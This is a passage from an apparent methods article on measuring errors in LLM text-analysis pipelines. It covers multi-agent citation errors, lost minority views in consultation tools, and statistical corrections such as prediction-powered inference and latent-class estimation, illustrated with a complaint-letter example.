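| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | 0% |

In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher but accounted for 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. The orchestrator writes the final text, so its mistakes go straight into the report, while a mistake in one of the researcher's notes gets there only if the orchestrator uses the note unchanged. A developer who looked only at how often each agent made mistakes would have fixed the researcher first.

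The scores also don't predict overall quality. The first row below is the product of the shares of correct sentences for the agents that write text in sequence, excluding AI-Q's planner and the extracts.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' scores multiplied | 8% | 17% | 3% |
| Weakest agent's score | 29% | 38% | 8% |
| Final-report sentences that their cited sources support | 59% | 29% | 7% |

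Multiplying the agents' scores gives too low a figure for all three systems. AI-Q's reports scored twice as high as its weakest agent, which would be impossible if every sentence had to pass correctly through every agent. The scores cover different sentences, since the researcher's score includes notes that never reached a report. A missing citation in a note also counts against the researcher even if the orchestrator later supplies it. To combine the agents' scores, a developer would need each agent's error rate on the material that the final report used.

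Hirsch and colleagues call the last row "citation recall", but it is precision in the sense used here, because it starts from sentences in the report. Their study doesn't measure what the reports left out.

The 84.7% also depends on how the method attributes errors. It traces each error backwards and stops at the first agent that failed, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The same happens when the orchestrator uses a note that the researcher failed to cite. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, but it also produced about 60 of the roughly 73 hallucinations traced to either the orchestrator or the researcher.

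In a larger test on 50 questions, telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages raised it to 69.7%. These figures have standard errors of three to four points, so chance could explain much of either gain.

Agents that summarised one document at a time had error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The systems use different models, so the number of documents summarised at once may not be the only cause of the difference.

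### Summaries of summaries

When there are too many letters to fit in one model call, a pipeline often summarises them in batches and then summarises the batch summaries. This can distort how common each complaint appears, even if no stage invents anything.

Suppose the company randomly divides its 100,000 letters into 1,000 batches of 100, and each batch summary mentions any problem that appears in at least five of its letters. Overheating appears in 10% of all letters and a loose handle in 2%.

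| | Overheating | Loose handle |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Batch summaries that mention it | about 976 | about 51 |

Overheating is five times as common as the handle problem in the letters, but 19 times as common in the summaries. A final stage that receives only the summaries might well leave out the handle, although 2,000 customers complained about it. It might also write that "most" of the material mentions overheating, which is true of the summaries but false of the letters. Passing on an accurate count for each problem would avoid both errors.

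Claim checks can easily miss errors about how common a problem is. A checker that looks for a supporting passage will approve "customers report loose handles" after finding one letter, whether one customer complained or 2,000 did. The same letter also seems to support "the handles come loose," which is an even broader claim. The checker has to compare claims about frequency against a count.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested directly for lost minority views. Its researchers collected 300 written opinions on each of ten questions about technology and public policy, and had five models summarise sets of different sizes. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. This measures recall without a list of required points, because each person checks for their own opinion. The company could similarly draw 200 random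 letters and check whether its report covers each customer's complaint.

The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs, which consistently underrepresented minority positions. The trained model's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. An average rating would also hide the problem, because a summary that covers only the view held by 90% of people still represents 90% of them.

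### Tests of government consultation tools

Governments face this task when they invite the public to comment on a proposal. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which proposes a list of themes for each question and assigns themes to every response. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials revised the list of themes, then corrected Consult's assignments one response at a time. They left the assignments unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

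Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they consider more important for policy than exact counts, but their figures for one question are less reassuring.

| Theme | Responses, according to Consult | Responses, according to reviewers | Consult's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | +27% |
| B | 277 | 329 | −16% |
| C | 109 | 142 | −23% |

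The same three themes lead both rankings, but a report based on Consult's counts would have named the wrong one as the most common.

Consult also rarely detected when a theme was missing from its list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times and Consult only 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so the tool had apparently recorded people with an unlisted reason as giving none. The 793 overstates the number of missing themes, because reviewers sometimes overlooked an existing theme or used "Other" for general negativity. Reviewers later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original, longer list, so much of the loss occurred while that list was being shortened, a step in which officials took part.

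*Consult Evaluation* (2025), a later test by the Incubator for AI, had 125 reviewers check 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers of the same response chose identical themes only 65% of the time. The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

The design favours that conclusion because every reviewer started from Consult's answers. A reviewer's answers differ from Consult's only by that reviewer's edits, but two reviewers' answers differ by both sets of edits. If two reviewers each change 27% of responses independently, both will leave a given response unchanged only 53% of the time. A very poor tool would still agree with reviewers less than they agree with each other, since they would make the same obvious corrections. But a plausible but wrong theme counts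 as agreement when both reviewers accept it.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much the starting point matters. It compares the department's tool with people who worked without seeing its output ("blind") and with people who edited that output.

| | Blind | Editing the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human-approved themes that the tool found | about 75% | 90% |
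| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different questions, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. The blind result is the better estimate of recall, and it means the tool missed about a quarter of the themes that people found independently. The department has people read a random sample of responses and revise the themes before the tool assigns them to responses. It considers this a better use of their time than checking the assignments afterwards.

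Minority views have been tested the least. The ranking test in the benefits evaluation left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so on a question with 5,000 responses, it could have missed a point raised by as many as 249 people. The evaluation did find that Consult performed equally well for people with and without a disability.

In 2025 the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes and could search the results. In September 2026, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team was still testing it on a few live consultations and planned to release it more widely in 2027.

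### When every sentence is supported

A text can have perfect precision and still mislead. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which used Consult for part of its analysis, asked the public which outcome of the water system mattered most to them. It received 1,616 answers on its main form and by email, and 361 explanations from people who chose "other". Nationalisation was the most common theme in these explanations, at 19%, which is about 69 people, or 4% of those who answered the question. The Commission published the figures needed to work this out, but a model summarising its document could write that "nationalisation was the top theme", cite it correctly, and still mislead readers.

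"Most respondents" is equally ambiguous here. The Commission received 50,114 responses, 96% of them through four campaigns organised by outside groups. A majority could mean about 25,000 people, or fewer than 900 if campaign responses are excluded. The Commission analysed some campaign responses separately because the campaigns had asked different questions.

Emphasis is even harder to check. If the company's report has 28 sentences on late deliveries and two on fires, every sentence may be accurate, and the report will pass a recall check that only tests whether it mentions fires. Including quantities in the required points, such as "about 10% of letters describe a hazard", catches some of these cases. The company could also have several managers read only the report and then estimate the share of hazard letters. If they typically guess 2% when the true share is about 10%, the report has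 misled them.

The letters alone don't determine how much space each topic should get, because a rare fire may deserve more than a thousand late parcels. In the Scottish consultation, officials split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each, because they knew what decisions the analysis had to inform. The company's managers have to make the same kind of choice when they list the points a report must cover. If they write the list before they see the report, it can't be influenced by what the model happened to mention.

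## Checking a random sample and correcting the total

Staff can estimate the share of hazard letters, the figure at the top of the company's report, by reading a small random sample of the letters. They could rely on that sample alone or use it to measure the pipeline's average error and correct the total.

### A cheap answer for every letter and a careful one for a few

Survey statisticians call this double sampling. Jerzy Neyman described it in 1938 for surveys where the quantity of interest is expensive to measure but a related one is cheap. The surveyor measures the cheap one on a large sample and the expensive one on a small random part of it. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein worked out the case where the answers are yes or no and a cheap test sometimes gets them wrong, as in the complaint pipeline.

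Machine learning researchers Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to medians, regressions and other statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They note that for a simple average, their method is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling.

Score each gold label and each machine answer as 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise. Over the whole archive, it is true by simple arithmetic that

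true share = machine share + average of (gold label − machine answer)

The company knows the machine share exactly because the pipeline has processed every letter. It doesn't know the second term, because nobody has read most of the letters. But the average of any quantity in a random sample equals, over all the samples that could have been drawn, its average in the archive. The company can therefore use

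corrected share = machine share in the archive + average of (gold label − machine answer) in the sample

The estimate is right on average regardless of why the pipeline makes mistakes or which letters it gets wrong, even if its errors are large, one-sided and concentrated in letters about toasters. The Rogan–Gladen correction, by contrast, assumes that the error rates measured on labelled letters also hold for the letters it corrects.

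Angelopoulos and colleagues require that the model hasn't learned from the labelled documents. If engineers tune the prompt on the audit letters, the pipeline will look more accurate than it is and the correction will be too small. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* therefore advises keeping gold labels out of prompt examples and training data.

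### What 500 letters can do

The company draws 500 letters at random from all 100,000, including the 8,000 for which the pipeline gave no usable answer. It counts a missing answer as a no, which makes the machine share 11.4%, compared with a true share of 10%.

| | Letters in the archive | Expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, marked yes | 7,200 | 36 |
| Hazard, marked no or unanswered | 2,800 | 14 |
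| No hazard, marked yes | 4,200 | 21 |
| No hazard, marked no or unanswered | 85,800 | 429 |

A perfectly typical sample contains 14 missed hazards and 21 false alarms. The average difference is (14 − 21)/500, or −1.4 points, and the corrected share is exactly 10%. A real sample will differ by chance. If it contained 17 missed hazards and 18 false alarms, the correction would be −0.2 points and the corrected share would be 11.2%.

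The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary from letter to letter. The difference is +1 for 2.8% of letters, −1 for 4.2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.028 + 0.042 − 0.014², or 0.070. With 500 letters, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.070/500), or 2.3 points. If the company used only the 500 gold labels, the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.090, and the margin would be 2.6 points.

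*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) breaks the variance down in the same way. Misses and false alarms offset each other in the raw total, but both add to the variance. A pipeline whose total is right only because thousands of mistakes cancel out is therefore no easier to audit than one with as many mistakes and a biased total.

The company can do slightly better by giving the machine answers less weight:

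corrected share = gold share in the sample + *w* × (machine share in the archive − machine share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the pipeline. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine answers are biased. Suppose that by chance 13.2% of the sampled letters are marked yes, compared with 11.4% of all letters, and that readers find hazards in 11.2% of the sample. The sample probably contains too many hazards, so the estimate should come down. A weight of 0.6 lowers it to 10.1%, while a weight of 1 lowers it too far, to 9.4%.

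For yes/no answers and a large archive, the best weight is the share of hazards among letters marked yes minus the share among all other letters, here 63% − 3%, or 0.6.

| | Margin with 500 labels | Labels needed for ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±2.6 points | 13,800 |
| Simple correction | ±2.3 points | 10,700 |
| Correction with the best weight | ±2.0 points | 8,200 |

Reading 8,200 letters at two minutes each takes about 270 hours. The number of letters falls to about 7,600 if the company accounts for the sample being a sizeable part of the archive. With a sample of 500, adding all 100,000 machine answers with the best weight improves precision as much as reading another 340 letters, or about 11 more hours of reading.

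This seems a poor return on a pipeline that is right about 93% of the letters. But a program that marked every letter "no" would be right about 90% of them and would add nothing. Precision depends on the correlation between machine answers and gold labels, which is 0.64 here. To a close approximation,

labels needed = (1.96 / margin)² × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − correlation²)

where *p* is the true share. A better pipeline makes each label go much further. With a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 99.5% and no missing answers, about 1,000 labels would be enough for a margin of half a point.

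The company can estimate the correlation from a small pilot before deciding how many letters to read. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this and warns that analysts who treat machine answers as gold labels will plan samples that are too small.

### When the machine answers make the estimate worse

The simple correction is more precise than gold labels alone only if the best weight is above one half. The complaint pipeline's best weight is barely above that, and would fall below it for a rarer category. Suppose hazards made up 1% of letters and the pipeline had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and no missing answers. Only 15% of the letters it marked yes would describe a hazard. With 500 labels, the margin would be 1.9 points with the simple correction and 0.9 points with the labels alone. Using the best weight, about 0.15,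 would reduce the margin to 0.8 points.

The company has to estimate that weight from the same few labels, so the weighted version can do worse than labels alone when the sample is small. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an earlier guarantee of improvement, whatever the quality of the machine answers, holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the weighted version improves on labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.045 for 500, so a pipeline with a correlation of 0.64 is well above it in both cases. For yes/no answers, the threshold is only a rough guide.

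Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate slightly biases the estimate and tends to make its interval too narrow. To avoid this, they choose the weight on one half of the sample, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the two results. This raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.06 for 500.

### Sampling some letters more heavily than others

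So far, each letter had the same chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning, which lets the chances differ as long as the analyst knows each one and none is zero. The method first trains a small statistical model to predict the gold label from the machine answer and other facts about the document. It then gives every document a corrected label:

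corrected label = prediction + (gold label − prediction) / probability of selection

The second term applies only to the documents in the sample. For the others, the corrected label is just the prediction.

If 500 of 100,000 letters are sampled at random, each has a 0.005 probability of selection. If the prediction for a letter is 0.03 and a reader finds a hazard in it, its corrected label is 0.03 + 0.97/0.005, or about 194. This is far too high for a single letter, but the letter had only a 0.5% chance of being read. Multiplying 0.97/0.005 by that chance gives 0.97, and adding the prediction gives 1, the true label. This works for any prediction, however bad, so the average of the corrected labels is right over repeated sampling. Egami and colleagues train and apply the prediction model on different parts of the data, so that it can't memorise the labels it is used to correct. They can also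 use the corrected labels as the outcome in a regression.

Unequal sampling is useful because some letters are more informative than others. Nearly all the letters marked no are harmless, but those marked yes or with no usable answer are much less certain. The standard rule is to sample each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its gold labels.

| Group | Letters | Share with a hazard | Letters to read |
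|---|---|---|---|
| Marked yes | 11,400 | 63% | 162 |
| Marked no | 80,600 | 1% | 236 |
| No usable answer | 8,000 | 25% | 102 |

This reduces the margin to about 1.5 points. An ordinary random sample would need about 930 letters to match it, even with the best weight. The company doesn't know the shares in advance, but a rough guess from a pilot gives most of the benefit.

The design also makes the estimate depend on very few letters. Readers will find only two or three hazards in the "marked no" group, and each represents about 340 letters in the archive, so finding one more or one fewer changes the total by a third of a percentage point. The usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable with such small counts, so the company should use an exact method for that group.

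Rare categories are even harder to count. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 letters report a battery fire, and the pipeline flags 600 letters, including 160 of the real cases. Staff can read all 600 in 20 hours and remove every false alarm. The other 40 cases are among the 99,400 unflagged letters. A random sample of 500 of those will probably contain none, in which case the rule of three implies that up to about 600 could remain. The company would then know only that the total is between 160 and about 760.

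Breaking the total down by product causes a similar problem. If 20 products are equally common in the archive, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 letters on each, and the margin for one product is about nine points even with the best weight. An analyst could assume that the pipeline makes the same errors on every product and pool the labels. Survey statisticians call this a model-based estimate. It usually has lower variance but can be biased if the assumption is wrong, as it was for the kettles and toasters. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) combines the two approaches by using labels from all tasks to improve the machine predictions, then correcting each task's estimate with that task's own labels.

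### Tests against labels alone

In the running example, 100 human labels give a less accurate estimate than the LLM labels, although Baumann and colleagues have claimed that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 LLM labels. The typical error of an estimate from 100 human labels is 3 points, while the uncorrected machine share is only 1.4 points too high. It takes about 460 human labels to bring the typical error down to 1.4 points. But a company without any human labels can't know whether its pipeline is off by 1.4 points or 14.

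Egami and colleagues compared the options on tasks with about 500 documents each, all already labelled by people. They used 100 of these labels and an older open-weight model. The table gives the typical error of the estimated share in percentage points, averaged across categories for tasks with more than two.

| Task | Model accuracy | Model alone | 100 labels alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
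| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The model's answers were as useful as about 35 extra labels on the misinformation task and about four on the toxicity task. On the emotion task, the uncorrected model had the smallest error, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time. The corrected intervals contained the true share at least about 94% of the time on all four tasks.

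Ludwig and colleagues, in the December 2025 revision of their guide, tested the correction on regressions. They drew 5,000 congressional bills, had an OpenAI model label the topics, and revealed the official human labels for 250 of them. They regressed the model's labels on the explanatory variables, then regressed the model's errors on the 250 bills on the same variables. Subtracting the second coefficient from the first gave the corrected coefficient. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt.

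The corrected 95% intervals had approximately the right coverage in every combination, while coverage of the uncorrected ones was often far too low. The corrected estimates always had a smaller mean squared error than estimates from the 250 labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 labels. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that a free lunch is possible, which seems to contradict Mani and colleagues, but both say the machine labels have to be accurate enough, as the labels of bill topics evidently were.

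The correction also weakens the incentive to search for a prompt that gives a convenient result. Ludwig and colleagues point out that corrected results estimate the same quantity whichever model and prompt the analyst uses. An analyst could still abuse the method by calculating ten corrected estimates and reporting the highest.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) got less uniform results in a wider comparison, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They tested both methods on four text collections, with labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models. On average across the collections, prediction-powered inference beat expert labels alone at every sample size, and design-based supervised learning usually did better still. But on one collection, about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than expert labels alone at every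 sample size, and they could not find the cause. They started at 200 labels because the methods became unstable below that.

These results fit Baumann and colleagues' finding that corrections reduce false effects but can greatly increase the number of real effects missed. A corrected interval is wider because it includes uncertainty that the uncorrected one left out, so with few labels it may include zero even when the effect is real. More labels would narrow the interval. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* notes that for a small archive, it may be cheaper to have people read everything.

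### Auditing the final answer or every stage

The audit compares a reader's judgment of the original letter with the answer that entered the total. Like the end-to-end test of Anthropic's Clio, it counts a missed hazard regardless of which stage missed it, and it also accounts for cases where one stage corrected another's mistake. The company therefore doesn't have to assume anything about whether stages fail on the same letters. The audit covers only the list of letters from which the company drew the sample, so it can't detect complaints that never reached the archive.

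Checking each stage separately would take more work and give a less useful total. Five stages with 500 checks each require 2,500 comparisons. The company would then still have to combine the five error rates into one, and doing that gave misleading results for Clio.

The final-answer audit doesn't directly show which stage caused an error. Staff can get a rough idea by tracing the 35 or so letters that the pipeline got wrong. Of the 14 missed hazards in a typical sample, ten come from letters with no usable answer, so the length limit is the obvious thing to fix. For the other four, staff can check whether the extracted record still mentions the danger. But the counts soon become too small to give a precise failure rate for a single stage. The sample contains about 40 hazard letters that got an answer, and if the extraction stage lost the crucial detail in two of them, its true failure rate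 could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

A company that wants to improve a particular stage should therefore run a separate test on letters chosen for that purpose, such as known hazards, and keep those letters out of the audit sample.

### Samples that aren't random and models that change

This method depends on random selection with known probabilities, but many organisations chose the letters they labelled in some other way. Staff may have labelled the letters that customers escalated, or the first 500 in a folder. Suppose they pick short, clearly written letters, on which the pipeline makes the usual number of false alarms but misses nothing. The correction is then −4.2 points, and the "corrected" share is 7.2%. That is twice as far from the truth as the uncorrected 11.4%, even though its margin of error looks reasonable.

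If the selection of letters for labeling wasn't documented, weighting can't correct for it, because nobody knows the weights. The labels can still help define a hazard or develop the prompt. A deliberately balanced set of labels is useful for testing a classifier, but even that misrepresents the archive unless the analyst knows how likely each letter was to be included.

Someone other than the pipeline's operators also has to select the random sample. If the operators know in advance which letters the readers will check, they can treat those letters with more care. An overseer can prevent this by choosing the sample after the run has finished and the answers are saved. Someone independent of the operators has to read the sampled letters, but it doesn't have to be the overseer.

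Saving the answers also protects against changes in the model. Providers can update a cloud model without notice, so a company that reruns the 500 letters a month later may be auditing a different model from the one that produced its total. The company should compare the gold labels with the saved answers.

A correction estimated from last winter's letters may not apply to next winter's, even if the model is the same. Egami and colleagues exclude this case because their method needs the documents to be available when the sample is drawn. A company that keeps receiving letters has to keep auditing, and small audits detect only large changes in bias. With two audits of 250 letters each, the measured bias would have to shift by about 4.6 points before the company could rule out chance.

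### Readers who make mistakes

The correction assumes that the readers' labels are correct. If readers miss one hazard in ten and never report one that isn't there, the corrected share will centre on 9% instead of the true 10%, however many letters they read.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated archives of 50,000 documents in which about 43% were true cases. Two imperfect readers labelled a tenth of the documents, and their majority label was used to correct the machine answers. In the middle of three scenarios, the corrected share was only 0.1 points off on average. But the nominal 95% intervals contained the true share in only 82% of runs in the easiest scenario, 57% in the middle one and 43% in the hardest. The likely reason is that readers, like survey interviewers, have personal habits that affect their answers. These habits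 varied between runs, so their effects averaged out over many runs, but they would not average out for a company with only one set of readers.

Regression results were worse. When the true slope was 1, the estimates were too low by about 0.4 in the easiest scenario and 0.85 in the hardest, and none of the intervals contained the true value. A majority vote didn't fix this, because both readers tended to fail on the same difficult documents.

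Chew and Williams correct for this by adding an expert, who relabels a random sample of the items the readers labelled. The expert's labels are used to correct the readers' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. This restored coverage to about 95%. In the middle scenario, it also raised the margin of error from about 1.3 points to 3.3, which shows how much uncertainty the shorter interval had left out.

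Showing the expert mostly documents on which the readers disagreed may have been a mistake for estimating a share. The expert labelled about 1,250 documents in that scenario, and the standard formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for 1,250 expert labels drawn evenly from the archive, with no help from readers or machine. The expert rarely sees a document on which both readers made the same mistake, and each one the expert does see gets a very large weight. Chew and Williams insist that the expert also check some of the documents on which the readers agreed, since these errors would otherwise go undetected.

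### Correct labels for the wrong question

The audit cannot detect specification error, where the instructions ask for something other than what the company wants to measure, because the gold labels contain the same error. Suppose the company wants the share of letters about defects that could injure someone, which is 10%, but its instructions ask whether anyone was injured, which is true of 3%. Even if the readers make no mistakes, when they and the model follow the same instructions, the corrected share will be close to 3%, with a margin of about 1.5 points or less.

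*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated study of how peaceful protests affect votes against a government. A complete codebook, the written definition that annotators follow, excludes violent events. An incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so annotators count riots as protests. Halterman and Keith simulated 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them with expert labels, and applied design-based supervised learning. They ran the simulation 250 times at each of several machine error rates, from 20% down to zero.

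The corrected estimates became more precise as the model made fewer errors, but they centred on the true effect only when the codebook was complete. With the incomplete codebook, they were biased at every error rate, including zero.

The simulation illustrates a logical point but can't show how common or large the problem is, because Halterman and Keith chose how many events were violent and what effect violence had. But their comparison of four real codebooks suggests that the problem could easily occur in practice. One codebook requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another requires "a large number" of people and includes riots. An article about youths smashing shop windows would count as reporting a protest under some of these definitions but not others. None of the definitions is wrong, since each suits a different purpose.

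Halterman and Keith argue that language models make this error more likely. Human annotators given a vague instruction to label "protests" ask whether a strike counts, which forces the analyst to decide, whereas a model given only the word "protest" simply returns plausible labels. An audit can bring those questions back if the readers are free to ask them and the company settles the answers before the labelling begins.

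A vague prompt does less harm than vague instructions to the readers. If the readers apply the intended definition and only the model works from a poor one, the difference between their labels is ordinary machine error, which the correction removes. Halterman and Keith list this case as unbiased in their table of designs, but advise against relying on a definition that exists only in an expert's head, because nobody else can reproduce the labels. If instead the model gets the full definition and the readers get an incomplete one, the correction moves a possibly good answer towards the wrong concept.

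They suggest two checks on a codebook. Specialists should agree that it covers every aspect that matters, and two experts working only from the written text should give nearly identical labels. The second check would catch instructions that leave near misses open to interpretation. It would not catch instructions that clearly ask about injuries when managers want to know about dangerous defects, because both experts would follow the instructions and agree. The company can find that mistake only by showing the managers some labelled letters and asking whether those are the letters they meant to count.

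## Models as the only checkers

Every correction in the last section needed someone to read a few hundred letters. If confidentiality rules forbid that, or nobody on staff knows the language, the company can only compare models with each other. Suppose two models label all 100,000 letters as hazard or no hazard, and their labels match on 92%.

### What 92% agreement can mean

Assume first that the two models are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each errs on a share *e* of letters, then

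2 × *e* × (1 − *e*) = 8%

which gives an error rate of 4.2%. Now suppose instead that both make the same mistake on 5% of letters. They still disagree on 8%, and each is wrong on half of those, so each has an error rate of 9%.

| | Independent mistakes | Same mistake on 5% of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 91.8% | 87% |
| Both wrong | 0.2% | 5% |
| Disagree | 8% | 8% |
| Error rate of each model | 4.2% | 9% |

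The company can observe only the sum of the first two rows, which is 92% either way. Two models that disagree on 8% of yes/no questions must have an average error rate of at least 4%, but their agreement rate gives no useful maximum. If all the shared mistakes are missed hazards, they alone lower the reported share by five points.

Shared mistakes also limit how well one model can check the other. With the second set of figures, the checker would flag only four of every nine mistakes, and half of its flags would be wrong.

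### Estimating error rates without right answers

Statisticians developed latent-class methods for this problem decades ago ("latent" means that nobody observes the true class). These methods need more than two sets of answers, or other extra information, and they assume independence.

A simplified case with three models, A, B and C, shows how they work. Suppose each model errs equally often on hazard letters and on other letters. If two models with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ make independent mistakes and agree on a share *a* of letters, then

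2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁) × (1 − 2*e*₂)

Three models form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown error rates. If A and B agree on 86% of letters, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%, the left-hand sides are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For model A,

(1 − 2*e*)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

so A errs on 5% of letters, assuming it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 10% for B and 20% for C, and nobody had to read a letter.

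In general, a model has one error rate for hazards and another for the rest. Three models therefore have six unknown error rates, and the true share of hazards is a seventh unknown. The frequencies of the eight possible patterns of answers, from three yeses to three noes, give seven independent numbers, which is just enough. Two models give only three numbers for five unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solved the two-test problem in medicine by giving both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations. The company could treat letters about kettles and letters about toasters as its two populations, but in the earlier example the classifier raised more false alarms on toasters, which would break that condition.

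Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a procedure for any number of raters. Camuffo and colleagues describe how to apply it to language models:

1. Start with a guess for each letter, such as the majority answer.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the share of hazards and each model's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each letter describes a hazard.
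4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The third step multiplies probabilities. Suppose 10% of letters describe a hazard, and three models each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If two say yes and one says no, the calculation is

hazard: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081

no hazard: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021

so the probability of a hazard is 79%. But if the two models that said yes always give the same answer as each other, their answers count only once, and the probability is 17%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even though it has the correct error rates.

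Usually the method has to estimate those rates too, and shared mistakes distort the estimates. Suppose B and C make the same mistake on 8% of letters, instead of the 2% expected if their mistakes were independent. Their agreement rises from 74% to 86%, and the equations give very different answers.

| Model | True error rate | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if B and C share mistakes |
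|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 13% |

The method counts agreement between B and C as evidence that both are right. It therefore ranks B far above A, even though A is the most accurate.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly makes the problem worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A latent-class model that ignored the correlation between repeated ratings underestimated error rates and gave intervals that were too narrow. The paper corrects this by adding a parameter for the correlation.

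*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) weakens the assumption in another way, by requiring the models' mistakes to be independent only among documents with the same true label and the same recorded features. If bad scans cause every model to make mistakes, the company can account for that by recording scan quality, but it can't account for an idiom that every model misreads if nobody has noticed the problem.

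### What remains without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the assumption. They prove that the models' answers are then compatible with any true share from 0 to 100%, because the answers might be unrelated to the truth, and the same pattern of yeses and noes would then appear whatever the true share was. Assuming that hazard letters get at least as many yeses as other letters doesn't help, because the two groups could still get equally many. A 95% confidence interval that is valid under such weak assumptions has to run from 0 to 100% at least nine times out of ten.

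Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity at least *b*, and the reported share is *r*, the true share lies between

(*r* + *b* − 1) / *b* and *r* / *a*

For the complaint pipeline, with a reported share of 12.4% and minimum rates of 90% and 95%, the range is 7.8% to 13.8%, which includes the true share among answered letters, 8.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give that value only if the company knew both rates exactly. The bounds require only minimum rates and also apply to a majority vote of several models, however many mistakes the models share.

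Unanimous answers can also bound the true share of hazards. In the earlier example, the models unanimously marked 9% of letters yes and 85% no. If outside evidence shows that at least 90% of the unanimous yeses are hazards and at least 98% of the unanimous noes are not, the true share lies between 8.1% and 16.7%. Unlike the bounds from Nakamura and colleagues, these allow for mistakes in the unanimous answers. Chen and colleagues also advise against reducing the answers to a vote count, since two yeses from reliable models are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones. When they used three models to label texts as toxic or not, recording which model gave each answer roughly halved the width of the range.

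The minimum rates still have to come from documents with known answers. The company might measure them on older letters that staff are allowed to read, but it would have to assume that the models do at least as well on the confidential ones.

### How often models share mistakes

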